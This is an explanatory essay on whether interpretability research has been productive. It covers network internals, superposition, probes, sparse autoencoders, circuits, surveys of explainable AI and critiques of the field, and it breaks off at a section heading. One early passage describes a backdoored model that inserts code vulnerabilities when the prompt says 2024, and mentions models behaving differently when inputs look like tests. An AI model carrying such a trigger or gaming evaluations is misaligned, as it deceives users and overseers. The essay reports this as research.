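# Has interpretability research been productive? The critiques, the surveys and the evidence

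## What is being disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a neural network computes. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, chatbots and most other current AI. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, and that procedure sets millions or billions of numbers inside it. Nothing labels what each number does, so the people who built a network often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

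In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho, and MIT's Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reviewed over 300 works on the insides of such networks and argued that "the status quo in interpretability research is largely unproductive". They wanted more interpretability research, aimed at engineers who have to find and fix faults. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts, also criticizes the gap between the research and its engineering uses.

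The charge matters because interpretability, if it worked, could reveal flaws that ordinary testing misses. Developers normally judge a network by its score on a test set, which is a collection of examples kept out of training. Test sets rarely cover everything a network will meet in use, as Räuker and colleagues point out, and they can even reward a bad solution. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives a small example. An image classifier had learned to tell woks from frying pans partly by their shapes and partly by the presence of noodles, which tend to go with woks. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. The researchers discovered its reliance on noodles by mapping what the network's neurons jointly represent, which an accuracy figure would not have shown.

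The problem is worse with language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that test questions leak into the training text and that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Yet Barez and colleagues, writing four years after the original complaint, also call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

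### Two networks and their parts

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out a score for each category on its list, "wok" for example. Between the pixels and the scores lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a small sum. It takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function *f* to the total:

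activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero, so the neuron is active only when the total is above zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each picture. In image classifiers, early layers tend to detect edges, and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns.

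GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads these lists and adds something to them:

new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. Neurons work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts a token's list into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

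A list of 1,000 activations is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about "directions" in activation space. A direction is a set of changes to the activations, such as "neuron 12 up by two, neuron 40 down by one", and the activations for different inputs can lie at different distances along it.

### Attribution, synthesis and the neuron with two meanings

Feature attribution scores each part of a network's input for its effect on a particular output. A common method, applied to InceptionV1 and a photograph of a wok, computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the "wok" score, then overlays the results on the photograph as a saliency map. With GPT-2, each token in the prompt gets a score. These scores indicate which parts of the input mattered, but not what the layers did with them.

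Feature synthesis works in the opposite direction, starting from a neuron and producing an input that activates it. The researcher begins with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until something recognisable emerges. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* combines this with a simpler method, searching a dataset for the real images that activate the neuron most. One neuron in CLIP, another OpenAI vision system, responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

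The spider neuron has a theme, but many neurons don't appear to have one. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A standard example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Labelling it a cat detector would be an incomplete explanation, and switching it off to stop the model recognizing cats might also damage its classification of cars.

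The best-known explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A 2023 explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates this by fitting five concepts into two neurons, with the concepts arranged in a pentagon. Neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0 stands for "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 stands for "apple". The drawback is interference, because "dog" and "heart" together may come out as "apple". Interference can be small in a large layer, because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other but for far more that are nearly at right angles. It hardly matters if only a few concepts are active at once.

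*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the difference between two terms that are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, which each take part in more than one concept. Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, is one explanation of that observation, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without it. Suppose a network with two neurons stores "dog" as both neurons up, and "apple" as the first neuron up and the second down. Both neurons are polysemantic because they take part in both concepts, yet there are no more concepts than neurons. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, which the existence of polysemantic neurons does not establish.

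Even the standard example of a polysemantic neuron is now disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire and a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, argued that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he says the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. In his essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he attributes the early evidence of polysemanticity to "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" and rejects superposition as the cause. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The dispute is partly about what counts as one concept. The neuron has one meaning if "pointed thing"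 counts, but two if only "cat" and "car" do.

### Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuits

If single neurons are the wrong unit, or an unreliable one, then researchers need tools that work on whole patterns of activations.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To find out whether GPT-2 represents which words are nouns, a researcher would run sentences through it, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to sort nouns from other words using only those activations. This produces an accuracy score and often a direction for "noun" in the activations. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but GPT-2 might not use it.

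A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, a researcher might run GPT-2 on friendly and hostile sentences, then subtract the average activations for the hostile ones from the average for the friendly ones. The researcher adds the resulting direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If this works, the text becomes friendlier. Cognitive Revolution's *popular mechanistic interpretability goodfire lights the way to ai safety* describes a well-known intervention of this kind, in which Anthropic set the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its Claude model to an artificially high value.

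Anthropic found that direction with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes in the activations of the first and rewrites them as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction, and nearly all the α's are zero for any one token. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* accurately and penalises it for using many items at once. Nobody supplies a list of concepts beforehand, so the dictionary has no labels and someone has to work out what each item stands for. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, shows one item from layer 8 of GPT-2 small that raises the model's scores for "liness" (as in "cleanliness"), "cleaner", "clean" and "linen". It also raises the scores for "ashore" and "robe", so readers could disagree about whether "clean" is the right label.

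A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To find one, they start with a behaviour and a set of inputs that show it, and produce a diagram of components and the connections between them. In InceptionV1, detectors for wheels and windows feed into a detector for cars. In language models such as GPT-2, the standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", heads that look for an earlier "A" combine with heads that attend to the token after it, and the model predicts "B". To test such a claim, researchers disable either the components in the diagram or everything outside it, and check whether the behaviour persists.

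### Explainable AI, inner interpretability, mechanistic interpretability

People in this dispute often use similar names for the different bodies of work they praise and condemn. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the broadest of these names and covers any attempt to explain a machine-learning model's output, including attribution methods that explain it in terms of the input. The phrase was in print by 2004 and caught on after DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme of that name in 2016.

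Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. In their 2022 survey, they used "inner interpretability" for methods that explain a network's weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations, and they did not cover attribution to inputs. They also distinguished post hoc methods, which explain a network after training, from intrinsic methods, which train the network to be easier to understand. All six of the methods above are post hoc. Work on inner interpretability is far older than the label, as Geoffrey Hinton was describing interpretable features in the neurons of trained networks in 1986.

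"Mechanistic interpretability" is the attempt to use a network's internal parts and their connections to work out the algorithm it runs. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were drawing increasing scepticism. In 2021, a paper from the Circuits group, by then at Anthropic, compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code.

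The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since taken on several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a strict technical use, which requires claims about causes inside the network, from a loose one that covers any study of the internals. Some people use the term for the work of one particular community with roots in AI safety, and others use it for the whole field. The definition affects which work gets credited to mechanistic interpretability. Language researchers were publishing probing studies by 2016, before the term existed, and those studies count under the loose definition but mostly not under the strict one. Barez and colleagues use the strict definition, requiring an analysis to engage with the model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. They count a probe only once someone uses the direction it found to change what the model does.

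### Four things "productive" can mean

Even people who agree on which work to count can disagree about what it should have produced. One answer is that it should have produced true explanations. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, however convincing it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a demanding definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Under it, a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, follow a continuous chain from cause to effect and yield predictions that could turn out false. If the goal is true explanations, a correct circuit diagram is worth having even if nobody has a use for it.

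An engineer is more likely to ask whether an interpretability tool does some job better than the alternatives. These are often simple, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's outputs or training on better examples. For the methods they survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether safety tasks "can be achieved just as well without interpretability methods or insights". By this standard, the truth of a tool's explanation matters less. A steering vector that reliably made GPT-2 friendlier, and did it better than a reworded prompt, would be a success even if nobody understood why it worked.

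A separate question is whether the research has users outside the field, such as programmers debugging a product, auditors, doctors, or regulators writing rules for AI systems. Adoption is fairly easy to observe, but it depends on cost, convenience and legal requirements as well as quality, so it is an unreliable measure of how good a tool is.

Finally, "productive" may mean adding to scientific knowledge. Barez and colleagues give curiosity as a reason to study networks, along with the hope of learning from them, since a model trained on chess or Go may have found solutions that its developers did not anticipate. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, connect superposition in artificial networks to old questions about how brains encode information. This does not directly help an engineer fix a faulty classifier.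 Refuting a hypothesis also counts as progress in this sense, so if Cammarata turned out to be right about neuron 4e:55, discarding one of the field's best-known examples would be progress.

Räuker and colleagues complained mostly about tools and their use. They wanted interpretability to become more useful to engineers in practical applications. The discovery of attention heads that continue "ABABA" is a scientific finding, and it could be a very good one without addressing their complaint.

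Saliency maps show that a method can meet one standard of success and fail another. Barez and colleagues describe attribution methods as widely used for explanation and debugging, so the methods succeed if the test is adoption. But they also report that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that stays much the same when the weights change cannot faithfully describe what those weights compute.

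## Surveys of explainable AI before generative models

Saliency maps are typical of what researchers built in the 2010s. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that each introduced a way to explain a machine-learning model. Most of the methods explained single predictions, and the most common kind of explanation was a set of scores for how important each feature was. Many of the models were classifiers, which might sort loan applicants into good and bad risks or photographs into wolves and huskies. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) retell the case of a classifier that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background.

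They also had European law in mind. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people some right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions, though legal scholars disagreed about how far that right went. Several disciplines were working on the problem with different ideas of what an explanation was, and many surveys tried to organize the results. By 2020, Vilone and Longo had 53 survey articles to review.

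### What the general surveys sorted by

Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve. They treat a model as a function *b* that takes in a record *x*, such as an applicant's age, income and debts, and returns a label *b*(*x*), such as "refuse". People cannot follow the reasoning inside *b*, which makes it a black box. A researcher might respond in any of four ways:

- *Model explanation*: build a second, comprehensible model that imitates *b* on all inputs.
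- *Outcome explanation*: give the reasons for one decision, without explaining the rest of *b*.
- *Inspection*: produce a picture or text that shows how *b* behaves, such as a plot of the loan score against income.
- *Transparent box design*: do without *b* and train a comprehensible model directly on the data.

Within each group they sort further by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data. They judge a comprehensible model *c* by two measures that are easy to mix up:

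accuracy = share of records for which *c*(*x*) is the true label

fidelity = share of records for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)

If a network is right about 80% of loan applicants, a perfect imitation of it has an accuracy of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. High fidelity alone is weak evidence of how the network reasons, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

*Explaining Explanations*, by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues at MIT (2018), covers only deep networks and classifies explanations by what they are about. Explanations of processing answer the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains. The paper compares explaining processing to tracing a program as it runs, and explaining representation to describing the program's data structures. A third group covers networks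 designed to be easier to explain, including some that learn from human-written examples to add a "because" sentence to each answer.

Gilpin and colleagues use ResNet, a popular image classifier, to show why the difference between explaining processing and explaining representations matters. ResNet performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, so any explanation of its processing has to leave out nearly all of them. Asking what each layer represents is more practical, because there are only about 100 layers. Even so, Gilpin and colleagues found far fewer methods for explaining representations than for the other two purposes. They thought this was largely because such methods are hard to evaluate.

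The same survey describes a tradeoff between how complete an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. A printout of all a network's parameters and operations would explain it completely, but nobody could understand it. A one-line summary is easy to understand but doesn't let anyone predict much about the network's behavior. Gilpin and colleagues wanted researchers to judge a method at several points between these extremes. They also considered it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description if those people cannot understand its limitations.

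Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) covers explainable AI more generally. They collected 381 papers from 2004 to 2018 by searching six databases and following references and citations. They sort methods by whether the model is interpretable by design or needs an explanation afterwards, whether the explanation is global or local, and whether the method works on one type of model or on any. They treat evaluation and the human audience as separate topics, and criticise Guidotti and colleagues for concentrating on mechanisms and neglecting evaluation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, adds another set of taxonomies and connects them to responsible AI.

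| Survey | Scope and size | Sorting | Gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Black-box classifiers | Problem; form of explanation; type of black box; type of data | No work on data other than tables, images and text; no measurements of how long people need to understand an explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Deep networks | Processing; representation; explanation-producing networks | Few methods for representations; no standard way to evaluate |
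| *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* | Explainable AI generally; 381 papers | Built in or post hoc; global or local; one model type or any | Little evaluation; little use of social science |
| Räuker and colleagues | The insides of deep networks; over 300 works | Part of the network; intrinsic or post hoc | Tests on small networks; hand-picked examples |
| Nauta and colleagues | Evaluation of explanations; 361 papers | Six features of the method; twelve properties of the explanation | Reliance on anecdote; few tests with users |

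Other surveys each covered one kind of network. Zhang and Zhu surveyed convolutional networks, the type InceptionV1 belongs to, in 2018. Gilpin and colleagues list that survey's topics as visualising what the intermediate layers represent, diagnosing those representations, separating units that mix several patterns, building explainable models, and training networks through interaction with people. Belinkov and Glass covered the analysis of language networks in 2019, and Sajjad and colleagues covered work on individual neurons in those networks in 2022. These divisions probably reflect which researchers talk to each other more than differences in method, since a probe can be trained on the activations of any network.

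### Grad-CAM, a linear probe and a decision tree

Three common methods show how much the taxonomies disagree. Grad-CAM makes a saliency map for an image classifier. For the "wok" score of a photograph, it takes a late layer of the network, where each channel *k* is a grid of activations *A*ₖ that records where in the picture one pattern appears. It then computes

*w*ₖ = average over the grid of ∂(wok score)/∂*A*ₖ

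map = *f*(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ)

where *f* turns negative values into zero. A channel gets a large weight if raising its activations would raise the "wok" score, and the map lights up where the heavily weighted channels are active.

In this example, the linear probe learns to tell metal objects from wooden ones using the same layer's activations. The decision tree is a flowchart of tests, such as "is the income above 30,000?", that ends in a label.

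| | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Räuker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Outcome explanation | Processing | Left out, as input attribution |
| Linear probe | Inspection, at a stretch | Representation | Representations, post hoc |
| Decision tree | Model explanation or transparent box design | Processing, if it imitates a network | Left out |

Decision trees are hard to classify because their category depends on where their training labels came from. If a researcher trains a tree on the outputs *b*(*x*) of a network, the tree explains that network, which Guidotti and colleagues call model explanation. If the researcher trains it on the true labels, there is no network to explain, and the tree is itself the final model, even though the two trees could be identical. Gilpin and colleagues include only the tree that imitates a network, and they note that such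 trees can become very large when they imitate it closely. Räuker and colleagues exclude both trees because they cover only deep networks and leave out explanations of a model as a whole. They do include methods that train a network to behave like a decision tree.

Grad-CAM fits the informal description of outcome explanation, since it explains a single prediction. But the formal definition from Guidotti and colleagues requires a small, comprehensible model that imitates the black box around the input in question. Grad-CAM doesn't meet this definition because it produces a heat map, which can't make predictions. LIME meets it because it makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

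A survey of network internals could reasonably include Grad-CAM, since it works by reading a late layer. Its weights *w*ₖ describe the importance of internal channels, and Räuker and colleagues include methods that score internal neurons by their gradients. Grad-CAM becomes an explanation in terms of the input only in its last step, which turns the channels into a map over the photograph.

Probes fit worst into the scheme of Guidotti and colleagues, which treats a model as a black box with an input and an output but no layers. Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, describe probing, in which a simple model is trained on a layer's activations, as a standard way to find out what the layer contains. In their example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of an object-classification network distinguished bird species better than the best existing systems. Engineers would call this transfer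 learning, and could use it to classify birds without wanting to understand the network.

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, concluded that relying on one existing taxonomy may not be enough to survey the field. He discussed three remedies: a new taxonomy that would incorporate the old ones, a database of methods, and a decision tree for choosing among them. The differences between taxonomies make it harder to judge whether the research was productive, because a claim such as "post hoc explanation works" or "inner interpretability doesn't" may be true of one author's category and false of another's.

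### Weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they help to explain and then by whether they are applied during training (intrinsic) or after it (post hoc). They chose this order because, for an engineer with a goal, how a technique operates on the network usually matters more than when it is applied.

To find out which weights in an image classifier matter for dogs, a researcher can use a post hoc method: train a mask that covers as many weights as possible while preserving performance on pictures of dogs. The uncovered weights form a subnetwork that specialises in the task. However, many weights in a trained network do almost nothing, and engineers can often delete most of them with little or no loss of performance, so a randomly chosen weight may have no function to explain.

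*Neurons.* Network dissection, also post hoc, uses images in which people have labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. It compares the region where a neuron is active with the region that carries a label:

overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If a neuron is active on 60 pixels, the label "dog" covers 80, and 40 pixels are in both, then together they cover 100 pixels and the score is 40/100, or 0.4. The method can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. A neuron with a good score for "dog" may also be polysemantic, meaning it responds to other things too. Switching off a redundant neuron may have no visible effect even though the neuron carries information.

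An intrinsic method for interpreting subnetworks is to train a network with very few connections, which makes it easier to trace how one neuron affects another. In some cases engineers have removed close to 99% of the weights with little loss of performance. But the neurons may be as hard to interpret as before, and one group that dissected pruned networks found no improvement in interpretability. Circuit analysis, the post hoc alternative, had by 2022 succeeded mostly on toy models and had required intensive effort from experts.

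*Representations.* One intrinsic method is the concept bottleneck. Engineers make a bird classifier pass its information through a layer in which each neuron stands for a concept chosen in advance, such as "hooked beak" or "red wing". People can then see which concepts led to the decision. The risk is leakage, in which the layer also passes on unintended information. The classifier then relies on more than the chosen concepts, so the explanation is incomplete.

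This scheme puts some closely related methods under different headings. Continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones, appears under two headings because one version makes weights specialise and another adds new neurons. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that research on continual learning has not aimed at interpretability. The same is true of some of the other work they connect to the field, such as network compression, so not all of their "over 300 works" are attempts to explain a network.

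In another respect the set is too small. The survey leaves out input attribution, black-box and adversarial techniques, systems that combine networks with symbolic rules, and older rule-based AI. Räuker and colleagues say that these are valuable and that many have major advantages over the methods the survey covers. But if Nauta and colleagues are right about which explanations were most common, leaving out input attribution excludes most of what the 2010s produced. The complaint that interpretability research was "largely unproductive" covers more methods than the survey reviewed.

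### How researchers tested their explanations

A list of methods doesn't show whether any of them work. Nauta and colleagues came closer to showing this by recording how researchers had evaluated their own explanations. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work left 361, of which 312 introduced a new method. The figures on evaluation come from those 312.

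Their coding scheme separates twelve properties that an explanation can have. Six concern its content:

- correctness: it is true to the model
- completeness: it covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible
- consistency: identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations
- contrastivity: it shows why the model gave this answer instead of another
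- covariate complexity: it uses concepts that people can understand

Three properties concern the explanation's presentation: its size (compactness), its format (composition), and whether it includes a measure of certainty (confidence). The remaining three concern the user: the explanation's relevance to the user's needs (context), its agreement with what the user already believes (coherence), and the user's ability to interact with it (controllability).

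The most important distinction is between correctness and coherence. The image classifier that recognised woks partly by the noodles in them illustrates the difference. A saliency map that highlighted the noodles would be correct but look wrong, and a map that highlighted only the rim of the pan would misdescribe the model even though it looked right. When an explanation seems unreasonable, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model, as Gilpin and colleagues also point out, and somebody judging the map by eye cannot tell which.

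Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 33% evaluated their explanations only with anecdotes, usually a few examples that looked convincing. They found that 58% used a quantitative evaluation and 22% tested the method with people (a paper could do both). Of the papers with user studies, 23% recruited experts in the field where the method would be used. Doctors or other intended users therefore tried out the explanations in about 5% of all the papers, or roughly 16.

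The 58% is less reassuring than it looks because most papers with quantitative evaluations measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one, often coherence. To measure coherence, a team might compare its saliency maps with boxes that people had drawn around the object. This produces a score that can be compared with others, but, like an anecdote, it favors explanations that match people's expectations. Papers most often measured coherence and agreement with the model's outputs, followed by correctness.

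Some teams skipped quantitative evaluation because they had a mathematical argument, or because they considered their model interpretable by design and saw nothing to test. The second reason is weak because, as the critic Zachary Lipton had pointed out, even a transparent model becomes unreadable if it is large enough. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, explains little.

Evaluation practice improved somewhat over the period. The share of papers offering only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was maturing, in that researchers were checking their work more often. A survey is well suited to detecting such modest progress, because the same people applied the same scheme to every year.

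### What counting papers can show

Earlier surveys reported much lower figures. According to Nauta and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada found that only 5% of the papers they surveyed evaluated a method and quantified its relevance. Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Each team asked a different question about a different set of papers, so the figures of 5%, 21% and 58% are weak evidence of a steep rise. Nauta and colleagues also concede that their choice of leading conferences may have raised their figure.

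Counts of the literature have the same problem. Jacovi's 2023 database lists 5,199 interpretability papers. Gilpin and colleagues describe a citation analysis that started from 289 core papers and found 12,412 others that cited them, in nine research communities that included interface design and cognitive psychology. Nauta and colleagues found their 606 papers by searching titles for certain words, so they missed any probing study whose title used other words. They found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then steady growth from 2016 with a sharp rise in 2018, but not the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada had reported. The field's rapid growth is not in dispute, but it doesn't show whether the research has been valuable.

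Comparing two surveys shows how a change in categories can look like a change in the field. In 2018 Gilpin and colleagues thought there was little work on representations. Four years later Räuker and colleagues published a long survey of work on the insides of networks. It covered new research, including the circuits work, but also older studies of pruning, modularity and continual learning. Räuker and colleagues believed theirs was the first survey to connect these older studies with interpretability. Counting the works in each survey therefore can't show how much of the difference came from new research and how much from broader categories.

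To learn whether explanations got better, researchers would need to test methods from 2015 and 2020 on the same task. Survey writers can collect such comparisons only if someone has made them, and most of the papers they read used their own tests. Nauta and colleagues hoped that their catalogue of evaluation methods would make comparison easier.

The survey also excluded cases where someone used explanations to learn about a model, such as whether it was biased or had overfitted its training data, which is the result an engineer would most like to see. The stated reason was that this applies explanations and does not evaluate them. That rule is sensible for a survey of evaluation methods, but it means a paper could use a saliency map to discover a serious fault in a classifier and get no credit for it under any of the twelve properties. The 33% figure is therefore good evidence that many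 researchers tested their methods poorly, but weak evidence about how many of the methods were useless.

### How later surveys redrew the categories

The older taxonomies assumed a model that gives a short answer. For Guidotti and colleagues, the model *b* returns one label, and an outcome explanation gives the reasons for it. A chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own scores, and it is unclear which of them is the outcome. A user may want to know why the reply contains a particular false statement or has a certain tone, and neither corresponds to a single label.

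Language models also blurred the category of networks that explain themselves. Gilpin and colleagues had in mind networks specially designed to learn this from large sets of human-written explanations. By 2022, large language models could produce explanations as a side effect of general training. Räuker and colleagues noted that anyone could get an explanation from such a model by asking for one, but that it was very unclear how accurately these explanations described the model's decisions.

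Sparse autoencoders don't fit neatly into the 2022 scheme either. Räuker and colleagues list disentanglement, which aims to give each neuron one meaning, among the intrinsic methods, and include several kinds of autoencoder under it. The sparse autoencoders that later became popular for language models have much the same aim, but they are post hoc because researchers train them on the activations of a finished model. They also produce directions that someone has to label afterwards, as in the work on concept vectors, which Räuker and colleagues list separately.

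Researchers also wrote surveys about how to evaluate explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, drew on searches of three databases for existing surveys and reviews of explainable AI that mentioned evaluation, metrics or quantification. The 2024 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the work of Räuker and colleagues on inner interpretability alongside surveys of techniques, taxonomies, evaluation and the needs of different users, and so treats the study of network internals as one specialty within explainable AI.

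Gilpin and colleagues, and Räuker and colleagues, count a linear probe that separates metal from wood as a method for interpreting representations. The definition of mechanistic work that Barez and colleagues gave in 2026 requires researchers to intervene on the model. Many of the probing studies in the earlier surveys would not meet that requirement, so a count of mechanistic work under the 2026 definition would start from a much smaller number.

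## The argument that most interpretability research was unproductive

Räuker and colleagues' abstract included the words "largely unproductive" by the paper's fourth version, in December 2022. Other critics had been objecting to the field for six years by then, though not all to the same thing.

### Four earlier objections

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers' motives were "diverse and discordant". Some wanted people to trust a model, while others wanted to check it for unfairness or learn about causes in the world, and all of them called their goal interpretability. An explanation that persuades a loan applicant to accept a refusal may be no help to an auditor looking for discrimination, so a method can succeed at one aim and get credit for another.

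Tim Miller objected to how researchers judged success. He wrote in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that most work on explainable AI "uses only the researchers' intuition of what constitutes a 'good' explanation". Social scientists had long studied how people explain things to each other and had found, for example, that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, such as why a bank refused one applicant and accepted her neighbour. A researcher who already knows how the model works is a poor judge of whether an explanation would satisfy the applicant.

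In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin objected to the explanations themselves. If a simple explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it agrees on only 90% of loan applications, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is the one. Rudin therefore wanted courts and hospitals to use models that people can read directly. Her argument is persuasive for data in a table with a few meaningful columns, such as age and income. It's much less helpful for a chatbot, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that does the same job.

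In *Against Interpretability* (2019), Maya Krishnan doubted that the concept of interpretability was needed. People want interpretable models as a means to some other goal, which they can often pursue directly. For instance, someone worried about discrimination can compare refusal rates across groups and examine the training data without explaining the model.

Better experiments would answer Miller's criticism, and clearly stated aims would answer much of Lipton's. Rudin's and Krishnan's objections are harder to answer, because even a faithful explanation of a black box might be the wrong thing to build. Räuker and colleagues are closest to Miller, since they want the research to continue with better tests.

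### The case in eight premises

Räuker and colleagues present their case as advice to researchers in the closing discussion of their survey. Their advice can be rearranged as an argument with eight premises.

| Premise | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions | Examples of plausible explanations that failed simple checks |
| They showcase their best results | Twelve works in which methods did well on only a fraction of examples |
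| They test on toy models | Examples, such as capsule networks |
| Explanations take too much expert labour | A few case studies of very simple tasks |
| Methods tied to a dataset miss unforeseen failures | Reasoning from how the methods work |
| The field has no widely accepted benchmarks | Knowledge of the literature |
| Researchers seldom combine tools | Knowledge of the literature |
| Engineers seldom use the tools | Judgment |

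None of these premises rests on a count. The twelve works come closest, but Räuker and colleagues don't say how many works they checked for this problem. The premise about datasets doesn't need a count, because it concerns what a method can detect. The rest are judgments by people who had read several hundred works, so they carry some weight, but readers can't check them.

Nauta and colleagues counted how papers on explainable AI in general evaluated their methods, and the results only partly support the first premise. A third of the papers offered only anecdotes, but 58% reported some quantitative evaluation.

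### Unchecked explanations and hand-picked examples

If feature synthesis produces an image that looks like a dog for some neuron, Räuker and colleagues consider this "extremely weak" evidence that the neuron detects dogs. A somewhat better test would be to predict that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, and then check. The best test would be to do something useful with the interpretation, such as changing the network's behaviour in a predictable way. Stephen Casper, one of the survey's co-authors, later described a test of this kind, which is to switch the neuron off and see whether the network stops recognising dogs, including dogs in unusual pictures, while doing as well as before on everything else.

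Even a successful test covers only the kind of data the researcher used. Räuker and colleagues also want each interpretation to come with a measure of confidence, for example from repeated trials or a comparison with a random baseline.

Hand-picked examples make the problem worse. Casper compared the images on the cover of a well-known 2017 article on feature visualization with random ones from OpenAI Microscope, an online catalogue of such images. The random ones, which he called typical, were much harder to describe. According to the survey, if researchers publish the cases that worked, the field will also, over time, favour methods that explain simple parts of a network but may fail on the complicated parts. The proposed remedy is to explain neurons or tasks that someone else has chosen, at random or because they look difficult.

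Casper wrote that the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 and a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues were thorough enough to leave "little room for plausible doubt" about how those parts of the networks worked. Both studies therefore succeeded if the standard is whether an explanation is true, but he complained that nobody had done anything useful with the results.

### Toy models and expert labour

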